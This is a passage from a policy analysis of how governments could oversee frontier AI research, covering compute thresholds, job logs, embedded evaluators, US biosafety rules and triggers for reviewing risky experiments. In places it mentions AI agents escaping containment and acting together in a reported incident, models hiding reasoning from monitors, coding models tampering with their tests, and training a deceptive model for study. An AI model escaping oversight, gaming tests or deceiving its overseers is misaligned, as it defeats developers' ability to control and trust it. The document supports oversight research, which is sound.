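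These rates are less certain than they appear. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and some estimates fit a trend to only a handful of models. Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks used to compare them. *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the improvement to better data, including data generated by larger models, so a capability may require little compute only after somebody has used far more to train a larger model.

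Gundlach and colleagues find that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline model. Recent transformers seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but they show a constant twofold advantage over a standard transformer, with no annual progress. The growth relative to the LSTM comes from using the same few innovations at ever larger scale. If much of the historical improvement was of this kind, the computing power needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods will fall more slowly than the table suggests, unless researchers find new methods.

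Defenders of thresholds can still argue that the most capable models usually take the most compute. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this as an exception. Legislators could let an agency lower a threshold as methods improve, but each reduction would cover more developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

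### Whether compute limits automated research

If AI systems take over AI research, researchers will become plentiful and chips for their experiments may run short. That shortage could determine whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or slows to a stop. Economists describe the feedback with a number r, the return on research effort. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software becomes 2ʳ times more efficient. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows unless something else, such as more compute, keeps it going.

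Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume threefold annual progress, and that a higher rate would raise the estimates. However, some of the gains attributed to research effort may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower the estimates. According to the article, compute will probably be a strong bottleneck, but there is still about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²¹, or less than four days on eight H100s.

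Automated researchers need chips for their own reasoning as well as for experiments, so a shortage would slow both. A company would need a great many chips to run a large automated laboratory, which strengthens the case for infrastructure oversight. But the companies most likely to try already have those chips for other purposes.

AI systems might also get around the bottleneck by looking for improvements that work at every scale, or by building better data and practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers objections to the second route, such as the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. The unreleased OpenAI model that found a better learning-rate schedule on the NanoGPT speedrun did so with a very small model.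 An AI system can therefore find such ideas with little computing power, though success on that benchmark doesn't prove that the idea works at the frontier.

### Why a draft treaty also restricts research

The strictest limits on compute appear in a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 2.4 × 10²⁵ run in the example would be 24 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

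Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and move it into a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16, running at half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. The limit is 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

The eight-chip server would still be legal and unmonitored, and by Barnett's figures it could support a good deal of research. Barnett is also one of the treaty's authors. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to verify. They call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for them:

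- Steady progress would reduce the size of the clusters that inspectors have to find.
- A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. They cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress.
- A different approach to AI might need far less compute than neural networks do.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, this would take just over a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

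To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

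Whether such a ban is needed depends on the purpose of the compute limits. Scher and colleagues want to keep a capability from appearing anywhere for decades, so even slow improvement in methods would eventually make the treaty ineffective. A government that only wants to know which companies are at the frontier can revise its threshold every year or two and leave small experiments unregulated, but it would have to accept that someone with a few chips may discover a method as important as the transformer before any official hears of it.

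## Whether computing records can show what an experiment is

A cap on chips can't stop a small group from finding a better training method, and a ban on research needs inspectors who can judge science. Some proposals therefore use chips and data centres to measure what a laboratory is doing, but apply the rules to its research. This works only to the extent that computing records can show what an experiment is.

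### What a cloud provider can see

As Heim and colleagues argue, a cloud provider can probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute each used. Large-scale training stands out because it keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while chatbot use rises and falls through the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because much of it consists of running the model.

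The provider cannot tell what data a customer trained on, let alone what an experiment is for. A laboratory that rents eight chips for a month could be testing a new training schedule, teaching a small model to hide its reasoning from monitors, or modelling ocean currents, and the bill would be the same. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will one day let customers prove such details privately, but they list customer evasion as an unsolved problem for classifying workloads.

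The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Allocation means how a company divides its chips among uses. A cloud host can't see most of that division, so the records have to come from the company.

### A log of every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could keep such records. The aim is to let outsiders verify a slowdown in which laboratories shift chips from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers.

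The company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours used (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also lists the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started. For a customer's request, the entry lists the model, the number of tokens, whether the exchange will be used in training and, unless the company has promised to keep no data, the text itself. One research entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration lists 96,000 chip-hours, a program called train.py and a dataset called web-mix-v9.

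Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs with the help of AI systems and staff. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, the preparation of training data, training itself, and internal use of models to support any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that the category has no precise definition. The company also estimates how many chips were idle, such as spares or newly installed chips.

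The table gives Dean and Larsen's example and applies it to a fleet of one million equal chips.

| Use of compute | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 640,000 |
| Serving customers, without using the exchanges in training | 19% | 190,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 40,000 |
| Other research | 4% | 40,000 |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2% | 20,000 |

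Exchanges that feed into training also help make models more capable, so the total for capabilities is 66%. In a second example of a company that has slowed down, the capabilities total falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

The company then publishes its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it has classed as something other than capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute, so that readers can judge whether the label fits. Dean and Larsen would put the figures in documents that carry liability, such as financial disclosures, to give the chief executive and board a reason to check them.

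In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen claim that additional auditing measures would limit the error to about 6% even if a company deliberately misreported. They don't specify in their summary whether this means 6% of the whole fleet or 6% of the compute used for capabilities research.

### Eight chips in a fleet of a million

An experiment on eight chips is a tiny part of a fleet of one million:

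8 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0008%

If the error is 6% of the fleet, it amounts to 60,000 chips, enough to run 7,500 such experiments at once. If it is 6% of capabilities compute, it amounts to 39,600 chips in the first example and 12,000 in the second, and even 12,000 chips are enough for 1,500 experiments. In either case, nobody can tell from the published shares whether a particular small experiment took place.

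The random sample would rarely include the experiment either. Suppose the experiment runs on some of the 40,000 chips in "other research" and the company draws its 30 projects from that category. The experiment makes up 0.02% of the category, so each disclosure has about a 0.6% chance of including it.

The records are much more useful for detecting large discrepancies. A company that claims to spend 20% of its compute on capabilities might be able to spend 26% without being detected, but not 66%. If someone wrongly filed the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run under other research, its 20,000 chips would make up half of that category, and a sample of 30 would almost certainly include it.

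An error of 6% of the fleet would make a very low limit hard to enforce. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5%, or 50,000 chips in this fleet, for capabilities research. An auditor could not tell a company that kept to the 5% from one that used more than twice as much.

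More accurate records would not solve the problem of a small dangerous test, because the scheme sorts work by whether it makes AI more capable, not by whether it could hurt anyone. OpenAI's July test of hacking skills was an evaluation, so the log would have correctly recorded it as internal use of a model, probably outside capabilities research.

The eight-chip experiment would have its own log entry, showing 5,760 chip-hours over 30 days, an owner, a program and a dataset. An auditor with reason for suspicion could read the program, but would then be reviewing the experiment itself. The log would still be useful for finding the right program and, after an accident, for tracing which agent started which job, provided the company kept the log where agents couldn't alter it.

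Overseers can use computing records to check the overall direction of a laboratory's research, such as whether it has moved a third of its chips to serving customers, but not to police an individual test whose danger depends on what the model does.

### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes a rule for deciding when a company should shift its compute. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company's research crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to less risky work. That work could include running existing models for customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer by improving the models or society's defences against them.

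Like Amodei's capability thresholds, the rule would leave companies alone until a specified point. The institute thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It prefers the rule to the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also stop people from using new chips for anything else. The institute leaves open which activities to slow, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how long policymakers have to decide.

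To run such a rule, officials would need to know how much of each company's research AI systems do, and how much faster that makes progress. Fist and colleagues want companies to share five kinds of information:

- what drives AI progress in general;
- which research tasks AI can automate;
- how far the company has automated its own research;
- how it manages the risks, and what incidents it has had;
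- what values and principles it trains its models to follow.

According to the institute, Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the threshold were a certain rate of progress, Anthropic could have crossed it by its own benchmarks but not by Epoch AI's.

Logs like Dean and Larsen's could supply some of the missing information. If every research entry records which agent started the job, an auditor can add up the chip-hours used by jobs that AI systems started. That total would be easier to check than Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, although an AI system can start a job without having had the idea for it. After a company crossed a threshold, the logs could confirm that its chips had moved, but they would not show where its best researchers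 had gone or whether the research that continued was the risky kind.

Nobody could operate this system today. The institute recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The center would also lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and build one fully verifiable data centre. Fist and colleagues concede that without such preparation their strategy "will be impossible to implement".

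### What embedded evaluators add

An embedded evaluator can ask a researcher what an experiment is for. Amodei wants evaluators to check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He considers embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and points to banks, where regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a similar case for inspectors who question staff and examine hardware, and argues that a laboratory would then find it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

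Before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team knew about the agents' messages, but the managers in charge did not grasp their significance. Records of chip-hours could not have shown this. An evaluator who worked near that team and talked to its staff, or who could read its internal messages, might have learnt of it weeks before the attack.

Outsiders with internal information can also test a company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This did not show that the risk was high, but METR could not have found the gap in the argument by counting chips. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's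 next risk report.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It has given up the right to block METR's reports, but can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

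OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, including partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Their access to people is much narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI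 replies that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

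| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six researchers for the whole company |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training, development and deployment of models | Rules on access and reporting not yet settled |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; approved contacts only |
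| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi objects that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which comes first in Amodei's description of the job. Anthropic's arrangement with METR does cover safety practices, but six people can examine only a small part of what a frontier laboratory does. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, makes this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he says, have whole teams of resident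 examiners. Krell's remark is a vendor's brief comment rather than a study, but METR's investigators needed AI agents to get through the transcripts of a single incident.

### Who checks the evaluators

METR publishes the most about its own independence. It relies on donations, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It still depends on their permission. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of the page.

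Other evaluators have closer ties to the laboratories. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessment, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. thezvi adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

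OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, though Apollo confirms in its own announcement that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

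The public can only partly check an evaluator's independence. If the parties publish their terms, anyone can read who pays the evaluator and who may delete what. But outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator softened a finding to keep its access, and neither the evaluator nor the company that chose it can settle that question convincingly. A public body could check more. Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed assessors would report directly to officials, who could compare their findings with the company's public statements.

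### The price in secrecy

A data centre's electricity bill reveals very little about its tenants' research, but a full log of jobs contains the names of employees, programs, datasets and customers, and the text of many customers' conversations. Anyone who stole the log would have a list of everything the laboratory was trying. Evaluators who can read internal messages will also see private remarks, and staff who know this may write less candidly.

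Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. To avoid relying on that judgement, the AI Futures Project would require a company to publish the results and most of the code from its required share of safety work. A company that used this work to improve its models' capabilities would fund it alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might keep the company's best code and methods out of these experiments to avoid leaking them, and the findings would then apply less well to the models it uses. The project would therefore start with a requirement of about 5% and allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

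Fist and colleagues think the commercial risks of disclosure are manageable. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, and that the public's interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's interest in hiding it. They would let companies keep some details of new breakthroughs from the public. Their argument is persuasive for general measures and for a company's overall degree of automation, but less persuasive for full logs and embedded access, which are useful because they reveal the details.

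Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from an evaluator who has seen everything. Suppose METR found that a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic could ask METR to remove the architectural details from its report. METR could say that it had removed them and that it disagreed with the removal, but readers would have to trust its finding without seeing those details.

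## Whether dangerous experiments can be defined and reviewed

An evaluator who can question a laboratory's staff and read its code still has to know which experiments could be dangerous. American biologists have worked for almost 50 years under rules that try to identify such experiments in advance, much like the research protocols that MacCarthy and Beier want for AI. Biology is also the closest precedent for choosing whether to oversee infrastructure or experiments, because the United States oversees both the places that hold dangerous organisms and the research that uses them.

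### Registered laboratories and approved experiments

The Federal Select Agent Program mainly controls who may hold several dozen dangerous germs and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and where they may keep them. An institution must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before it may keep any of them, and the registration covers only particular rooms or buildings. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. These rules apply to both companies and universities, whoever pays for the research. The program also requires prior approval for a few experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to drugs.

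A register of large data centres would resemble this program only loosely, since most chips are never used for anything dangerous. The weights of a model with proven hacking ability are more comparable to a vial of Ebola virus. Officials could list such models and specify who may hold them, though neither that list nor the program's own can include something that nobody has made yet.

A separate set of rules covers genetic engineering experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts them into six categories in its *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

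| Example of an experiment | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and this could make disease harder to control | At least 15 days of public comment; approval by the NIH director and a local committee |
| Copying genes for toxins so strong that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight is a lethal dose | Approval by NIH's Office of Science Policy and a local committee |
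| Putting engineered genes into people | Approval by a local committee and any other responsible regulator |
| Adding genes to microbes that cause human disease | Approval by a local committee |
| Creating genetically altered mice that need only the lowest level of containment | Nothing; the researcher notifies the committee when the work starts |
| Buying such mice | Nothing |

The researcher makes the first risk assessment, starting with the organism. Organisms in risk group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. The researcher then considers how the experiment will use the organism. For example, a laboratory may grow dengue virus at the second of four containment levels, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with it.

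The local group, called an institutional biosafety committee, then checks the assessment and the containment level. It must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. NIH admits that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process". The categories make it manageable because they give committees a starting point and keep most experiments from going to federal officials.

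### Gain-of-function research since 2024

Other federal policies cover dual-use research, whose results someone could use to do harm, and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. In 2012, for instance, two teams published experiments that had made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The government issued policies on such work in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and replaced them with a single policy in 2024.

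In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH carried out the order through notices from May and June 2025, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy.

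The new policy defines dangerous research by its outcome instead of by a list of organisms. Federal money may not support work with any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

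Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal fits the definition. If it might, they and a review group at their institution assess the risks and benefits. A single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. A researcher whose work may have come to fit the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

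The word "achieves" is hard to apply in a rule about permission, because nobody knows what an experiment will achieve until it is over. The policy therefore has a category of "potential" dangerous research, in which experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Agencies may fund this work after review. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions will need a defensible way to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely potential one, and that a list of germs cannot make that distinction.

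Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, welcomes case-by-case review of these grey areas and argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists could cover everything biologists will come up with. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will add confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

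The 2025 suspensions give some support to the second fear, that a definition broad enough to cover unknown dangers also covers a lot of work that few people had in mind. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. A few of the tuberculosis projects may still have been risky, for example if they made the bacterium resistant to drugs.

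Whether review prevents accidents is harder to establish, because prevented accidents leave no record. Better reporting would make it easier to judge. Outsiders now have to request NIH's incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, NIH (2026) proposes that institutions post every report online, including those too minor to send to the agency. The draft would also let a single committee member approve several classes of low-risk research, which the current rules forbid.

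Companies that make DNA to order are biology's nearest counterpart to cloud providers, and they face the same problem of defining what is dangerous. Until this autumn they could compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October a federal standard would require them to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, the government hadn't issued the promised guidance. So even oversight at the supplier may require someone to judge the science.

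### Research without federal money

The Guidelines cover all genetic engineering research at any institution that receives NIH support for such research, whoever funds the particular project. The main penalty is the loss of NIH funds, and a company that takes no NIH money can ignore the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would widen the rules from genetic engineering to biohazards in general but keep the link to funding, and it asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance elsewhere.

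The July policy has the same gap. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, although refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation.

Nearly all frontier AI research would fall into this gap, because companies and their investors pay for it. The government could attach conditions to its contracts with AI companies, but a company could avoid them by declining the contract. A review system for AI would therefore need a statute that applies regardless of funding, as the Select Agent Program's rules do.

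### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Review could cope with a large number of AI experiments. NIH doesn't require a committee to approve every individual trial, and an AI laboratory could likewise register one protocol for a thousand small trials. Speed is harder to deal with. The 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the example takes about four weeks on 20,000 H100s, so a 90-day review would take more than three times as long as the run. A company that plans such a run months ahead could have the review done while it prepares. But an AI agent that chooses its next experiment at any hour can't wait for a committee, so reviewers would have to approve limits for it beforehand, such as how many chips it may use and which systems it may contact.

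AI also lacks agreed categories of danger. Biologists can assign a virus to a risk group because doctors have seen what it does to patients. AI models have no comparable records, and their abilities can change with each round of training and each new tool. NIH's two steps would still suit AI, because a reviewer could rate the model first and then assess what the experiment lets it do. The Guidelines warn that harmless-looking sequences can combine into an organism riskier than any of its sources. AI reviewers would need a similar warning, because a rating based on a single agent would have missed what roughly 700 agents did together in July.

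Local reviewers are harder to keep independent in AI than in biology. A university appoints its own biosafety committee, but it rarely stands to gain or lose billions of dollars from one experiment. In AI, many of the people best qualified to review a frontier experiment work for the company that wants to run it or for a competitor. Lorica is wary of private testing firms modelled on credit-rating agencies, because banks paid those agencies to grade securities and many bad securities got top grades. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Local reviewers will usually know the equipment better than outsiders, so they could reasonably handle routine work while an outside body judged the most dangerous experiments.

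AI research differs most from biological research in containment. A virus can mutate, but it doesn't look for ways to escape, as an AI model might. A well-maintained high-security laboratory that can contain Ebola this year can contain it next year, but a barrier that contains one AI model may fail against its successor. Biologists can also work with weakened organisms that are very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. An AI laboratory can use a weak model for some experiments, but not to find out how well its strongest model can hack. However, nobody can shut down an escaped virus, whereas staff can shut down the computers an escaped AI agent runs on, unless it has copied its weights elsewhere.

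The July policy on pathogens generally does not cover purely computational research, even when the research produces a design for a new germ. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the germ. That threshold is reasonable for germs because a design does nothing by itself, but an AI agent with a network connection can plan an action and carry it out without anybody building anything.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

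Amodei wants "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and whoever drafts them will have to define the term. Existing definitions differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, applies it to the use of AI to design better AI.

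Lorica asks whether a coding agent's improvements to a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and trains a model, would count. They probably would under Noahpinion's definition, so a ban based on it would forbid what frontier laboratories already do every day. They would not count under Anthropic's definition, which a company could also avoid for a long time by having one employee approve each new model, however little the employee understood.

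Lorica distinguishes between a bounded improvement and one that improves the process for making further improvements. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose a coding agent fixes a memory fault so that training runs 5% faster. The fix looks bounded if the pipeline trains a weather model, but if it trains the agent's next version, the same fix speeds up the process that produces coding agents. An inspector couldn't tell which model the pipeline trains by reading the code.

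He then asks about an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. This is a stronger candidate because the agent now helps decide the direction of the research. A law could avoid the disputed term and name the acts that matter, for example:

- an agent starts a training job above a certain size without a person's approval;
- a laboratory puts an agent's changes into a frontier model before anyone has reviewed them;
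- a model chooses the data or training tasks for its own successor.

Inspectors could check most of these against a log of jobs and approvals. Under such a law, a coding agent whose work an engineer reviews would count as an ordinary tool. The engineer's review is the weak point, because if agents propose 1,000 changes overnight, spending one minute on each takes almost 17 hours, and the company will be tempted to approve changes in bulk.

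Even with a clear definition, someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough to help build the next one. Lorica likes the idea of evaluating internal models before they do this work, but he doubts a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals that would require a company to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in research. Customers can't give the model access to the company's training systems, so their experience may reveal little about what it would do there.

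### Safety work that also improves capability

A coding model that tampers with the tests meant to check its work is unsafe and annoying to use. Training it to stop makes it safer and also gives customers a better product. Anyone applying a rule that slows capability research but not safety research has to classify this work as one or the other.

Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capability as capability research. This broad definition makes it harder for a company to relabel its main research as safety work. But they apply it inconsistently, because they also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capability, which is more than none. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with computing that it has classed as non-capabilities research.

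A broad definition of capability research works if the aim is to publish how a company divides its computing. It overstates capability research somewhat, but it does so for every company, and readers can still see large changes. It does more damage under a strict cap. If a company could use only 5% of its chips for capability research, a project to stop a model from cheating would compete for those chips with work that simply makes the model smarter, and managers might well choose the latter.

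The law could classify projects by the researchers' purpose instead, which would protect the anti-cheating project but give everyone a reason to describe their work as safety research. It could also classify them by results. The laboratory would test its model before and after a project and count the project as capability research if scores rose by more than a set amount. That would be fairer, but the results would be available only after the work was done, so they could be used to correct a company's accounts but not to decide whether to let a project begin.

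### Why safety tests cause accidents

A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful only if it shows the most a model can do. For a hacking test, staff give the model good tools, plenty of time and realistic targets, and switch off the filters that would make it refuse. Each choice makes the test more accurate but would also make an escape more harmful. Testing a weakened model in a bare environment would be safer, but the laboratory might then conclude that a dangerous model was safe to release.

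Lorica accepts that researchers need realistic environments, particularly in cybersecurity, but says this doesn't justify unrestricted access to outside systems. A laboratory can build imitation companies and websites for a model to attack, although these cost money and a capable model may detect that they are fake.

The number of tests matters as well. Suppose each run of a test has a 0.1% chance of an escape, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is:

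1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real runs aren't independent. Agents in the same environment face the same weak points, so one flaw can let many of them escape, and they may help one another. A reviewer should assess how likely the whole series of tests is to cause an escape. When OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, a barrier that looked safe for a single agent would not have been enough.

Biologists have a similar argument about gain-of-function research. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that restricting carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. But a gain-of-function experiment may create a virus that would not otherwise exist, while a hacking test usually measures skills the model already has. Training that makes a model better at hacking is a closer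 parallel, so there is a stronger case for restricting such training than for restricting tests.

### Five experiments and three triggers

A law could require review when an experiment concerns a listed topic, when it involves a sufficiently capable model, or when the model has access to the outside world. The following invented experiments show how these triggers differ:

- **Large training run.** A company pre-trains a general-purpose model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster with no internet connection.
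- **Hacking test.** Staff ask a frontier model to break into practice machines on a network they believe is sealed.
- **Efficiency trial.** Two researchers try a new learning-rate schedule on a very small model, using eight chips for a day.
- **Deceptive model.** Safety researchers train a small model on an isolated computer to hide its aims, so that they can study how to detect deception.
- **Overnight agent.** A frontier model edits training code, starts jobs on 200 chips and keeps the best results while its supervisors sleep. It can download software from the internet.

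In the table, the topic list contains hacking, weapons, deception and recursive self-improvement. The capability trigger depends on test results, and the access trigger depends on the connections the laboratory plans to give a model.

| Experiment | Topic | Model capability | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Missed | Caught only once there is a model to test | Missed |
| Hacking test | Caught | Caught | Missed, because the laboratory believes the network is sealed |
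| Efficiency trial | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Deceptive model | Caught, though the immediate danger is small | Not caught | Not caught |
| Overnight agent | Depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement | Caught | Caught, because of the downloads |

A topic trigger is easy to understand, and a laboratory can apply it before an experiment begins. But it would needlessly delay the experiment with the deceptive model, which has few skills and no way to escape, and a regulator should want that kind of research. It would also cover a student testing a weak model's hacking skills. It would miss the large training run, because general training has no particular topic. Adding "capability research" to the list would cover that run, but also the efficiency trial and thousands like it.

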